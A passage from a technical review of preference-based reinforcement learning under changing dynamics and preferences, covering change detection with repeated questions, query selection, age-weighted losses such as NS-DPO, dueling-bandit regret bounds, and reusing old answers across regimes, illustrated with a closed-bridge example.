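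Immediately after a change, the agent has no answers to predict from, so it starts with a vague guess. Suppose it considers every probability of a "road" answer, from 0 to 1, equally likely. If a change came before all three repeated questions, the probability of three "road" answers is 1/4. Without a change it is 0.17%, so the likelihood ratio is still about 148 to 1. Two "road" answers give a ratio of about 23 to 1.

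Suppose also that the agent assumes a 2% chance of a change before each question. Its probability that a change has occurred rises to 8% after one "road" answer, 36% after two and 79% after three. These figures are lower than the 14%, 57% and 91% in the table because the agent doesn't know what to expect after a change and allows for a change partway through the three questions.

### False alarms from human error

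The number of repetitions the agent needs depends on how often people reverse an answer for no good reason. The table uses error rates from other studies. Its first and last rows assume that the preference reverses completely and that the error rate is the same before and after the reversal.

| Assumption about errors | Accidental reversal | Odds after two reversals | Odds after three | Chance of three accidental reversals in a row |
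|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human error rate in the ANOLE tests | 6.2% | 229 to 1 | about 3,460 to 1 | 0.02% |
| Bridge example | 11.9% | 64 to 1 | 510 to 1 | 0.17% |
| Bridge example plus 10% random answers, as Christiano and colleagues assumed | 15.7% | 33 to 1 | 192 to 1 | 0.39% |
| Simulated error rate in the ANOLE tests | 20% | 16 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 0.8% |

Two reversals are enough when the person is careful and the question is clear, but four are needed if the error rate is 20%. Even a small chance of error adds up if the agent keeps testing. With the bridge open, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 610 questions.

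All these figures assume independent errors, which is doubtful when someone sees the same question three times in a minute. They may repeat their last answer for consistency, or take the repetition as a hint that they were wrong. Spreading out the repetitions would probably be safer, as would using different old questions that depend on the same stretch of bridge.

The agent also needs an estimate of how firm the old preference was. If it has only one earlier answer to a question and a new answer disagrees, the earlier one may have been the mistake. For a question as clear as the one about the fork, two answers from the same unchanged situation disagree 21% of the time, so one disagreement with one old answer is weak evidence that the situation has changed.

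This makes random checks of a large database inefficient. Suppose 90 of 1,000 stored answers concern the fork and all 1,000 came from equally clear questions. If the agent repeats questions at random and compares each new answer with the old one, the closure raises the expected rate of disagreement only from 21% to about 27%, so the agent would need roughly 500 questions to reach odds of 100 to 1. Asking only about the fork takes three or four questions, but the agent needs a reason to look there, such as an unexpected transition at B.

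Some changes are harder to confirm even with the right question. When the delivery robot's motor weakens, the probability of preferring the ramp clip drops from 87% to 40%. A person who knows about the weak motor will still often choose the ramp, so CUSUM takes about eight questions on average to confirm the change. This delay matters less because the two options are so close that the robot also loses less each time it chooses the ramp.

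### Learning from mistakes

Repeated questions interrupt the person at moments the agent chooses. The agent could instead act on the person's old answers and wait for a complaint. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* proves that an agent needs such feedback, and the proof also shows how many mistakes the agent makes without it.

The proof considers T rounds and two actions, A and B. Action A is right until the switch and B is right from then on, and the switch is equally likely to come at any round. An agent that ignores feedback sees the same things no matter when the switch comes, so it can't time its change of action to match. If it chooses A in round t, it is wrong with probability t/T, and if it chooses B, it is wrong with probability 1 − t/T. Its best strategy is to choose A for the first half of the rounds and B for the second, which leads to about T/4 mistakes on average,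 or 25 in 100 rounds. An agent that corrects itself after the first error following each switch makes at most K mistakes in K switches.

The bound of K mistakes assumes that the person reacts to every error and that each reaction reveals the right action. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't explicitly handle mistaken feedback. If the agent at the fork instead asked for one noisy comparison per trip and changed route only when CUSUM gave an alarm, it would make about 3.3 bad trips per closure. It would also get a false alarm about once every 610 trips, however rarely the bridge closed.

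The bound of T/4 depends on a switch that leaves no trace in what the agent observes, but many changes of dynamics do leave one. If the agent knows that the person wants short trips, it will switch to the road after ending up on the detour, without any feedback. A reopened bridge leaves no trace while the agent uses the road, but the agent could go and check the bridge. In the proof, no action would help the agent.

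The paper also reports tests of language-model agents with simulated users, 40 in a household task and 20 in a shopping task. The agents were tested on one set of user preferences, then on another after more practice with feedback. They received no feedback during the tests, so the success rates below measure what they had retained.

| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
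|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Feedback after mistakes only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household task, the agent that asked questions only before acting did worse after the switch than an agent with no memory. Its notes had made it confident, so it stopped asking and didn't discover that they were wrong. In the shopping task, the same agent did better than the one without memory. This may be because the shopping preferences were drawn again at random, which would have left some old notes correct. The household preferences were systematically reversed, so the old evidence was wrong in a consistent direction, as it was with the bridge.

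### Detecting a switch during a conversation

In the household and shopping tests, preferences changed between phases. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a switch in the middle of a tutoring session. The tutor is a language model with two interchangeable sets of additional weights, one for explaining things directly and one for asking the student questions. After each reply from the student, a small classifier called a router selects one of the two sets based on the conversation so far.

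Another language model played the student. At a random point between the second and seventh of the tutor's eight turns, the student began to prefer the other style without saying so. The researchers ran 500 lessons for each direction of the switch. The router had learned only from lessons in which the preference stayed the same.

After the student's preference changed, the router chose the newly preferred style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of the 1,000 lessons and never chose it in 33.8%. It responded immediately more often when the student began to want questions (48.0%) than when the student began to want explanations (31.6%). Some of the lessons in which it never chose the new style are excusable, because a change at the seventh turn leaves only one turn to respond. But only about a sixth of all lessons had a change that late, so they can explain at most half of these failures.

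Shen and colleagues also point out that satisfaction recovered quickly. The share of student replies without a complaint fell from 84.9% before the switch to 62.5% at the switch, then rose to 74.3% one turn later. However, the original language model, which had no router, recovered almost as much, from 64.1% to 73.7%. The recovery is weak evidence that the router detected the switch, since a language model can respond directly to a complaint in the conversation.

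Detecting a change from comparisons would probably be harder. The simulated students said things like "ask me a real question instead", which shows more clearly than a reversed comparison that something is wrong and how to fix it. This experiment and the household and shopping tests changed what the user wanted but not the dynamics, so they don't measure how well an agent would combine complaints with its own prediction errors.

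### Questions about what the agent does now

An agent also has to decide which new comparisons to request. A common approach is to train several reward models on the same answers and ask about the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this often selects behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. Answers about such behaviour may improve the reward model overall, but they do little to improve the agent's current decisions. They call this problem query-policy misalignment.

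Their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes:

- It draws questions only from the agent's most recent trajectories, usually the last ten.
- Half of the transitions it uses to update its estimates of action values come from those recent trajectories, and half come from the whole record.
- It cuts each answered pair of segments into 20 pairs of shorter snippets with the same label, to get more training data from each answer.

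Hu and colleagues compared QPA with two earlier methods, PEBBLE and SURF, on six simulated movement tasks and three manipulation tasks. A program answered the questions by adding up the true rewards in each segment. With 100 answers on a walking task, QPA scored 803, SURF 611 and PEBBLE 389. An agent trained on the true reward scored 949. On a running task, also with 100 answers, QPA scored 653, SURF 462 and PEBBLE 521. The manipulation results are less clear. QPA opened a door in 84% of trials and PEBBLE in 80%, but PEBBLE's results varied so much over five runs that the difference is weak evidence that QPA is better.

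QPA also did better than PEBBLE in a small test with 100 human answers, which the researchers supplied themselves. Adding only the recent questions to PEBBLE improved its results, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the other two changes. Performance fell when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history.

They explain the advantage with an error bound. Let ε be the reward model's average error in the situations that the current policy reaches, and let α be the average error in the agent's estimates of action values under that reward model. The average difference between the estimated and true values is then at most

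ε / (1 − γ) + α.

With a discount factor of 0.99, reward errors can be multiplied by up to 100. The bound involves only situations that the policy reaches, so a limited number of questions should focus on those. But a change of dynamics can alter which situations the policy reaches, even if the policy stays the same. An agent that enters the bridge as usual now ends up on the detour, where it may never have asked a question, so a small ε from before the closure gives no assurance after it.

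*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which selects questions by how likely the behaviour is under the current policy. Heo and colleagues warn that selecting by likelihood alone makes the agent's guidance too local, and that the reward model tends to overfit to early answers, so PoLiCER also resets the reward model and the action values that depend on it when the agent's value estimates indicate a problem. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on movement and manipulation tasks. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also object that work on choosing questions neglects how little behaviour the stored comparisons cover.

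### Choosing questions after a change

The case for asking about recent clips seems stronger when the dynamics change, though none of these experiments changed them. Ten trips after the bridge closes, an agent that chooses clips from its last ten trips asks only about behaviour that is still possible. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, PEBBLE chose from the last 100. If the agent did the same here, two trips picked at random would both come from after the closure only about 1% of the time.

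Selecting clips by their likelihood under the policy is riskier. Hu and colleagues measured misalignment by how likely the current policy was to take the actions in a clip. By that measure, an old clip of a successful crossing fits perfectly as long as the agent still prefers the bridge, even though the crossing is now impossible. The agent can correct for this by including its current model of the dynamics, T̂, in the score:

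fit of a clip = Π π(a | s) T̂(s' | s, a),

where the product runs over the steps in the clip. The old crossing then scores zero, because T̂ gives no chance of reaching the goal directly from B.

Recent behaviour can also be too narrow. An agent that always takes the bridge has no recent clips of the road, so it can't ask which of the two is better. Once it switches to the road, it has no recent clips of the bridge, so it won't ask about the bridge even if the bridge reopens. *PB²* (2025) may offer a remedy, as it trains several policies side by side and draws questions from the recent trajectories of all of them. If one policy used the bridge and another the road, the agent could compare the two routes using clips that both reflect the current dynamics. This would require extra trips. Wider questions also reduced QPA's performance, which suggests that the agent should use them only when it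 suspects a change.

Methods that choose questions by uncertainty don't recheck answers that seem settled. After 90 answers about the fork, several reward models fitted to the same database will all predict "bridge", so the agent has no reason to ask again. Berlekamp's volume, which ANOLE uses to choose questions, also gives it no reason to ask when all the remaining candidates favour the bridge. The agent therefore needs a separate rule for repeating some questions it considers settled, either on a schedule or after a surprising transition.

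*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri and Jain, 2025) comes closer to combining the necessary parts. Its method starts with a database of older answers that may be biased, collects new answers, and tracks uncertainty about both the reward and the dynamics. But it is designed to find one best policy, which is a different problem from following a task that changes.

Choosing better questions also doesn't remove the old answers. QPA keeps fitting the reward model to the whole database, so the 90 old answers about the fork would still outweigh the first few dozen new ones. Resetting the reward model, as PoLiCER does, wouldn't help if the agent then retrained it on the same answers.

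## Giving old answers less weight

An agent can give every answer less weight as it gets older, without working out what changed or which answers the change affected. This limits how long outdated answers can mislead it, but answers that are still correct lose weight just as fast.

### Weights that shrink with age

Number the stored answers from 1 to N in the order in which the person gave them, and choose an age weight ρ slightly below 1. The usual cross-entropy loss then becomes

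loss(r̂) = − Σ ρ^(N − k) [ μ_k(1) log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ_k(2) log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) ],

where the sum runs over all answers k. The newest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it ρ, the one before that ρ², and so on. With ρ = 0.95, an answer loses half its weight for every 13 or 14 newer ones, and after 90 newer answers it has about 1% left.

At the fork, the agent has 90 old answers. If all answers count equally, it takes about 76 new ones to reverse the fitted preference. If answers are weighted by age, the total weight of the new answers has to reach 0.84 times that of the old ones, which takes 12 new answers when ρ = 0.95. With 9,000 old answers, it would still take 12, while an unweighted fit would need over 7,500.

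However, the agent can never accumulate much evidence. The effective number of answers is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise estimate. For weights w it is (Σw)² / Σw², and with age weights it can't exceed

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ),

which is 39 for ρ = 0.95. A person could answer the same question for a week and the estimate would be no more precise than one from 39 answers.

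This does little harm at the fork, where the preference is strong. It does more harm for the delivery robot with the weak motor, because a well-informed person who judges decisions prefers the ramp clip 40% of the time, which is close to even. The table gives derived figures for several values of ρ. The last column shows how often the fitted preference would wrongly favour the ramp at a random moment long after the last change.

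| ρ | Largest effective number of answers | New answers that reverse 90 old ones at the fork | Chance of misjudging the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 6 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 12 | 10% |
| 0.98 | 99 | 27 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 41 | 0.2% |
| 1 (no age weights) | no limit | 76 | falls towards 0 |

The right choice of ρ depends on how often preferences change, which an agent usually doesn't know. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that data from the same people over time can show whether and how their preferences change. Without such data, choosing ρ means guessing how often they will change.

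Age weights also have no effect on a question that the agent stops asking. If all 90 answers about the fork are old, their weights shrink by the same factor and their proportions stay the same, so a model that scored each choice separately would still prefer the bridge. In a neural network, newer answers about other choices may shift this preference, but not necessarily in the right direction. Reducing the weight of old answers makes it easier for new ones to outweigh them, but the agent still has to collect new ones.

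### Windows and restarts

A sliding window keeps the latest answers at full weight and ignores the rest. A window of 39 answers has the same effective number of answers as age weights with ρ = 0.95, but it needs 18 new answers to reverse the preference at the fork instead of 12. Age weights react sooner because they put half their total weight on the newest 13 or 14 answers, while the window spreads its weight evenly over all 39. A window does get rid of old answers completely, so an agent with no new ones to replace them has no preference at the fork instead of a wrong one.

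*Pref-GUIDE* uses a window for a different purpose. It turns a person's running ratings into comparisons, but compares only ratings given within the same five seconds, because it assumes the person's standard hardly changes in that time. Ten ratings give 45 possible pairs, and ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as equal. A comparison can stay in the training data long after its window has passed, since the drifting standard affected both ratings alike. This protects the agent if the person gradually becomes stricter, but not if the ramp later becomes a bad choice.

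An agent that uses restarts gives every answer full weight until it detects a change, then starts over. If it runs the CUSUM test on repeated questions, three "road" answers in a row are enough to detect one. Between changes, its estimates can become as precise as the number of answers allows. This makes restarts attractive when changes are rare and sudden, but less so when the dynamics drift gradually, because there may never be a clear moment to restart.

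Just after a restart, the agent has few answers to learn from. If it keeps only the three "road" answers that set off the alarm, the best fit to them is an infinitely large difference in score, because they are unanimous. The reward model therefore needs a penalty on large values to give a sensible result. Deleting the old answers would also mean losing the whole database after a false alarm, so it is safer to set them aside.

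### A worked method from language-model training

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies age weights to the training of language models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons of two responses to the same prompt without fitting a separate reward model. DPO instead scores a response by how much more likely the trained model π is to produce it than a fixed reference model π_ref is.

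Their version, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), adds a time stamp t to each comparison. At the current time step t_now, it minimises

loss(π) = − Σ ρ^(t_now − t − 1) log logistic( τ log[π(a⁺|x) / π_ref(a⁺|x)] − τ log[π(a⁻|x) / π_ref(a⁻|x)] ),

where x is the prompt, a⁺ the preferred response and a⁻ the rejected one. The constant τ controls how strongly the method keeps π close to π_ref. Suppose τ = 1 and training has made the preferred response twice as likely as before while leaving the rejected one alone. The formula then gives the preferred response a two-in-three chance of winning the comparison. With ρ = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. Age is measured in time steps here, so all the comparisons from one step have the same weight.

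Son and colleagues make no assumption about when or how preferences change, but they do limit the total. If θ_t is the set of numbers that describes the best policy at step t, then

Σ ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B.

The drift budget B may go into one large jump or many small steps, but the designer has to know it in advance. For policies whose scores are linear in d known features, the shortfall in expected reward is then at most on the order of

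d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4),

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. To halve this bound, someone has to collect 16 times as many comparisons. Standard results for fixed preferences need only four times as many. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of comparisons at every time step, so n grows with time. If B grows at the same rate, as it would if a bridge kept opening and closing, the bound gets larger with more data and guarantees nothing.

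The first NS-DPO experiment simulated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps, with eight features. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually to a new direction over the next 33, and then stayed there. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the test comparisons correctly for values of ρ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did much worse. The theoretically recommended value is ρ = 1 − (B / (d × steps))^(1/2), where d is the number of features and B is the drift budget, about 3.1 for this rotation. This gives ρ ≈ 0.94, which is within the range that worked.

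The researchers also tested DPO with a sliding window. Windows of 33 and 10 steps both ended up about as accurate as NS-DPO, though the window of 10 took longer to train. Larger windows did worse because they included conflicting preferences from before the change. The window of 33 suits this test perfectly because preferences had been stable for exactly that long, but in practice nobody would know to choose it. NS-DPO reached its final accuracy in fewer training steps and was less sensitive to its setting. Fewer training steps save computing time, but the experiment doesn't show that NS-DPO needs fewer human answers.

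### Tests with Llama 2

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, on three kinds of simulated drift.

In the first experiment, the preferred answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt as text didn't help much, perhaps partly because the time step used for testing never appeared in the training data.

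The second kind of drift was sudden. One reward model labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81 out of 100. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% or less of the comparisons, NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally well. With more disagreement and a late switch, DPO learned the old preferences, while NS-DPO stayed above 50%.

This is mostly due to the weights. After a switch at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but with ρ = 0.95 they have 65% of the total weight. So if the two reward models always disagree, 80% of the labels DPO trains on are wrong, while in NS-DPO the wrong labels have 35% of the weight. With about 100 comparisons per step, the effective number of comparisons was close to 3,900. For an agent that gets one new answer per trip, it would be 39.

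In the third dataset, the preference moved from helpful responses to safe ones. NS-DPO led by up to about 20 percentage points when the switch was late and drastic, and by over ten when the preference moved gradually. For the sudden switches, however, the researchers calculated ρ from the true time of the switch, using a formula that gives 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A real system wouldn't have the time of the switch, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

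NS-DPO did as well as DPO when preferences never changed, which suggests that weighting answers by age is a low-risk precaution when data are plentiful. But all the drift in these experiments was generated by programs, not by people changing their minds, and in the most favourable cases nearly every preference reversed.

The reward model in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adapts by reading examples of a person's choices, without being refitted. The paper finds that comparisons alone aren't enough for this, because each one shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. It adds response times, which carry information about strength, and proves that the model can then identify the underlying reward. An age-weighted fit has to estimate strength from how often people choose each option, so adding response times might help it adjust sooner after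 a change. They could also mislead, since someone still working out what a closed bridge means may answer slowly even if the road is clearly better.

### From changing tastes to changed dynamics

NS-DPO models what people want from a language model and has no transition dynamics. Giving old answers less weight in the same way could help an agent whose environment changes, but only if several conditions hold.

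Giving old answers less weight can help only if the person judges by regret and knows that the dynamics have changed. Otherwise, their answers don't change when the dynamics do, and giving the old ones less weight only discards evidence.

The drift budget would have to measure changes in preference, not changes in T. The number of changed transitions is a poor guide to ρ, because one altered transition reversed the preference at the fork, while roadworks on a shared stretch did not change it.

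People must also keep answering questions about the choices that matter, because NS-DPO's guarantee assumes that the data cover the relevant responses well at every step. A language model can still produce either response after preferences change, but the agent can no longer cross the bridge in two steps, and it can't learn this from a low weight on the old clip.

### What bandit theory guarantees

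The theory of dueling bandits shows how well any method can keep up with changing preferences. In each round, a learner picks two of K options, called arms, and finds out which one wins the comparison. In the non-stationary version, the probability P_t(i ≻ j) that arm i beats arm j may be different in every round t.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, applied dynamic regret to comparisons. If the learner picks i and j, its regret for the round is

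½ [P_t(best ≻ i) + P_t(best ≻ j) − 1],

where "best" stands for the best option in that round. After the bridge closes, a learner that picks the bridge for both places adds 0.45 per round. It adds 0.23 if it compares the bridge with the road, and nothing if it picks the road twice. Asking a useful question therefore has a cost in this setting. *ANACONDA* (2022) also uses dynamic regret, because no single option may remain a good benchmark when preferences change.

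Saha and Gupta prove two kinds of bound on dynamic regret, given here without constants and logarithmic factors. Over N rounds with S switches, the bound is √(SKN) if the learner knows S in advance and S√(KN) if it doesn't. Not knowing S therefore doubles the bound with four switches and makes it ten times as large with 100. For preferences that drift, the bound is V^(1/3) K^(1/3) N^(2/3) if the learner knows V, where V is the sum of the largest changes in any preference probability from one round to the next. No method can improve on the bounds for known S or V by more than constants and logarithmic factors. In both cases, the average regret per round falls towards zero if changes are rare enough. If preferences can change substantially in every round, the average may never fall.

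Their algorithm never discards a round. It keeps a weight for each option, raises the weight when the option wins and, after every round, gives each option a small share of the total weight. An option that has lost for a long time can therefore recover quickly when it starts to win. The switching step in a belief about regimes has the same effect.

Counting every change is pessimistic, because many changes don't affect which choice is best. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, count only significant shifts. A shift is significant once every option has been clearly worse than the best over some stretch of rounds since the last significant shift. "Clearly worse" means a total regret of at least √(K × length of the stretch). For the bridge and the road, this takes about 14 rounds of choosing the road while the bridge is open, or about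 10 rounds of choosing the bridge while it is closed, so a three-round closure doesn't count.

Whether a learner can track significant shifts depends on how preferences between different pairs are related. Suk and Agarwal construct a case with three options in which a coin toss before each round decides the preferences. Option 1 always beats option 3 on heads and always loses to it on tails. Option 2 is always nearly tied with both, so it is safe and there are no significant shifts. But every comparison comes out 50–50 on average, so the learner can't tell which option is safe. In the worst case, any algorithm has a dynamic regret of at least N/8. Saha and Gupta's bounds hold but don't help, because the preferences change in about half the rounds.

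Two assumptions rule out such cases. Both concern an option's margin, which is how far its probability of winning a comparison lies above 50%. When i ranks above j and j above k, the first assumption is that i's margin over k is at least as large as i's margin over j and j's margin over k. The second is that i's margin over k is no larger than the sum of those two margins. The three-option case breaks the second assumption, because one option is certain to beat another even though both nearly tie with the third. When both assumptions hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm has a dynamic regret of about √(K(L + 1)N) with L significant shifts, and it doesn't need to know L. The Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score, satisfies both assumptions at any one moment, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to a person who answers as that model predicts.

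*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) applies discounting of old data to a family of models that includes logistic ones like Bradley-Terry, and aims for methods that are efficient in both computation and data. Online mirror descent updates an estimate as each observation arrives, so the learner doesn't have to refit the model to all the past data.

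None of these bandits has transition dynamics. The learner can pick any two options in every round, and its choice doesn't affect which options it has next. But an agent on the detour can't compare the bridge with the road until it gets back to the fork, and asking about a new clip may require a trip to record it. The guarantees fit best when each round is a whole trip from the same starting point. They then cover changing preferences between routes, but they don't describe how a change at B affects the choice at F.

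### When age is a poor guide

The main objection to age weights and windows is that they treat age as a sign of error. After the bridge closes, an old preference for the road over the footpath still holds, but an answer about the bridge is wrong even if it was given only a minute before the closure.

More good evidence is lost when answers cover many topics. Suppose one question in ten concerns the fork and ρ = 0.95 applies to the whole database. Each answer about the fork then has 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 times the weight of the next one, so the effective number of these answers is only four. Two mistaken answers close together could reverse the agent's preference even though nothing had changed. Measuring age separately for each topic would avoid this, but someone has to decide what counts as a topic.

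*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models keep up with a user's changing preferences in simulated conversations spread over six months. It covers both old preferences that still hold and ones that have changed. By default, a preference qualifies for a recall question once the user hasn't mentioned it for 30 days. If the preference has since changed, the original version is one of the wrong answer choices. A model that ignored everything older than a month would avoid some of these wrong answers but fail on the old preferences that still hold.

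Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, try to forget only what has become wrong. (Their method has nothing to do with the PEARL that infers a latent task variable.) It chooses responses from language models for particular users and estimates its own uncertainty along many directions, which correspond to combinations of features such as formality or length. Ordinary methods of this kind only ever become more certain. This one does the following after each response:

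1. It compares the user's rating with its prediction and reduces its uncertainty along the direction of that response, as usual.
2. If the error is larger than the user's recent average, it adds uncertainty back along the same direction, in proportion to the squared error.
3. It caps the uncertainty at its original level, so the method can forget what it learned but can't become less certain than it was at the start.

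Greater uncertainty makes the method try alternatives more often. If a user who liked short answers starts to prefer long ones, the method tries different lengths again without relearning how formal the user likes answers to be.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the method on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, and simulated the changes in preference. With moderate drift, it scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the response with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than windows and discounting. This is the most direct evidence that selective forgetting can work better than uniform forgetting. But the method still relies partly on recency, because it regularly retrains its network on recent observations.

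It also learns from numerical ratings once it is in use, and comparisons are much noisier than ratings. If the agent predicts "bridge" with 88% confidence and the person says "road", the error is 0.88, far above the average of 0.21 in a stable situation. About 12% of answers would therefore trigger forgetting when nothing had changed. A version for comparisons would have to wait for several surprising answers or check the agent's own transitions before forgetting.

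### Storing answers by regime

Uniform forgetting is especially wasteful when old conditions return. Run and Ding treat recurring conditions as a different memory problem from one-way wear, because the agent will need its old evidence again.

Suppose every question is about the fork, and the bridge closes after 90 answers and reopens after another 30. The table shows how many answers the agent needs after each change before its fitted preference is correct again.

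| Method | After the closure | After the reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Age weights, ρ = 0.95 | 12 | 11 |
| Window of 39 answers | 18 | 22 |
| Restart after a CUSUM alarm | 3 | 2 |
| Separate store for each regime | 1 | 0 |

The figures for restarts assume that the person makes no mistakes and that the agent knows how strong each preference was. An agent can instead keep a separate store of answers for each regime, provided it can recognise which regime it is in. It starts an empty store when the bridge closes, so a single answer sets its preference. When the bridge reopens, it returns to the first 90 answers at full weight.

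If the agent isn't sure of the regime, it can weight each answer by the probability that it came from the present one. Let b_k(i) be the agent's belief in regime i when it received answer k, and b_now(i) its belief now. Treating the two beliefs as independent, the weight is

w_k = Σ b_k(i) × b_now(i),

summed over the regimes. Take an answer from a time when the agent was 98% sure that the bridge was open. If it is now 89% sure that the bridge is blocked, the answer has a weight of 0.13. If it later becomes 98% sure that the bridge is open again, the weight returns to 0.96. An age weight can only fall.

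Completely separate stores would also waste evidence, since a new store for "closed" would start without the many answers that the closure doesn't affect. A sensible design would share answers between regimes by default and separate only those that the regime affects. The agent would have to learn which answers those are. Nobody appears to have tested regime-based storage with human comparisons.

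An agent could also learn how the preferences themselves change. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, the thesis in which people's preferences switch between modes, calls this pattern of switching "reward dynamics". To learn it, the thesis uses hierarchical comparison queries, which are designed to reveal the preferences within each mode and what makes a person switch modes. It selects queries by volume removal, choosing the one whose answer should rule out the most remaining explanations.

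At the fork, the agent could ask which route the person prefers after seeing the bridge open, and which after seeing it closed. It could ask both questions before any closure happened, so that the second answer was ready when needed. But the person would have to imagine the closure correctly, and the agent would have to anticipate it, because there would be no stored answer for a failure that nobody foresaw.

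## Reusing old answers under the new dynamics

Even after the closure, an old answer in favour of the bridge is evidence that the person wants to save steps. An agent that infers this wish can work out that the road is now better without asking new questions about the fork. But the same old answers may fit several different wishes, which can lead to different choices once the dynamics change.

### Fitting one reward to answers from several regimes

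The agent looks for a single reward function r that explains all the answers, but it interprets each answer with the dynamics that were in force at the time. If T_k stands for the dynamics when the person gave answer k, the loss becomes

loss(r) = − Σ log P(answer k | r, T_k),

where P is the regret model, calculated with the optimal advantages that r produces under T_k. The agent can minimise it as follows.

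1. It starts with a guess at r.
2. For each regime, it works out the optimal advantages under that regime's dynamics.
3. It predicts every answer from the advantages of the regime the answer came from, and compares the predictions with what the person chose.
4. It adjusts r to reduce the loss and returns to step 2 until the loss stops falling.
5. It plans with the final r and the current dynamics.

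This extends the regret-based fitting in Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, which used one set of dynamics throughout. The figures for the bridge are again derived.

Suppose the person loses c points for every step and the agent has to estimate c. The bridge is better by 2c points before the closure, and the road is better by 3c points after it. Setting c = 1 fits both the 90 old answers and the ten new ones, so the two sets no longer conflict. The old answers alone give an estimate of c = 1 with a standard error of about 0.16, so the agent can switch to the road as soon as it knows about the closure.

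To do this, the agent has to store more than two segments and a label:

- the state that followed each action, including the last one in the clip
- the time of the answer, or the agent's belief about the regime at that time
- the wording of the question
- what the person had seen or heard about the environment.

The last item matters because T_k should be the dynamics as the person understood them, and that understanding may be out of date. The agent also has to keep its old models of the dynamics, or the transitions needed to rebuild them. GrBAL, for instance, does not keep a record of earlier regimes.

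When the agent isn't sure which regime an answer came from, it can average the regimes' predictions, weighting each by how likely it thought that regime was at the time. Misdating some answers does little harm. If the agent files ten of the 90 old answers under "closed" by mistake, its estimate of c falls to about 0.54, but it still chooses the road. If it misfiles more than 36, the estimate turns negative, so the agent concludes that the person enjoys extra steps, and it takes the detour.

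Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because Step 2 solves a planning problem for every regime each time the agent adjusts r. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the existing regret-based algorithms as brittle and notes that researchers have tested them only in simple grid worlds. More regimes would make the calculation harder still.

### What unlimited answers can establish

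In the same 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues prove, under demanding conditions, that answers based on regret are enough to identify the best behaviour in a task. The dataset must contain every possible pair of segments of a given length, each infinitely many times. The person must judge by regret, and the learner must assume the right preference model. The learner must also search all reward functions and discount factors for a reward function with the lowest possible loss. That function then has exactly the same optimal policies as the person's true reward function.

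A function with the lowest possible loss predicts the right probability for every pair, so it ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward function. Regret is never negative, so the top-ranked segments are those that contain only optimal actions. Together, these segments show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. This proof requires only that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and that when two segments have equal regret, people choose each one half the time. It doesn't depend on the logistic curve or any particular amount of noise.

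But the theorem compares the two reward functions under one set of dynamics and doesn't guarantee that they agree under another. Suppose two people are at the fork. The first loses one point per step, as before. The second loses nothing for walking but loses two points at a toll gate where the road begins. While the bridge is open, both have an optimal advantage of 0 for entering the bridge, −2 for entering the road and 0 for every later step. They answer every question about decisions with the same probabilities, so we couldn't tell them apart even with infinitely many answers. After the closure, the first person should take the road, losing four points instead of the seven they would lose on the bridge route. The second should still take the bridge route, which they can walk without losing any points.

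The agent that estimated c avoided this problem by assuming that every step carries the same penalty, which ruled out a toll when the answers alone could not. The assumption is reasonable if the designer knows that the person cares only about time, but it can fail badly if the person cares about other things.

The agent can also ask a question that the two people tend to answer differently. After the closure, the first person prefers the road with 95% probability and the second with 12% probability, so about three answers give odds of 100 to 1. Before the closure, the agent could ask which one-step clip has the better immediate outcome. The first person is indifferent, but the second prefers the bridge clip with 88% probability. Reaching the same odds with this question takes 11 to 14 answers on average, but the agent can collect them in advance.

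Questions about immediate outcomes can also miss necessary information. Knox and colleagues prove that partial return fails to identify the best behaviour in three kinds of case.

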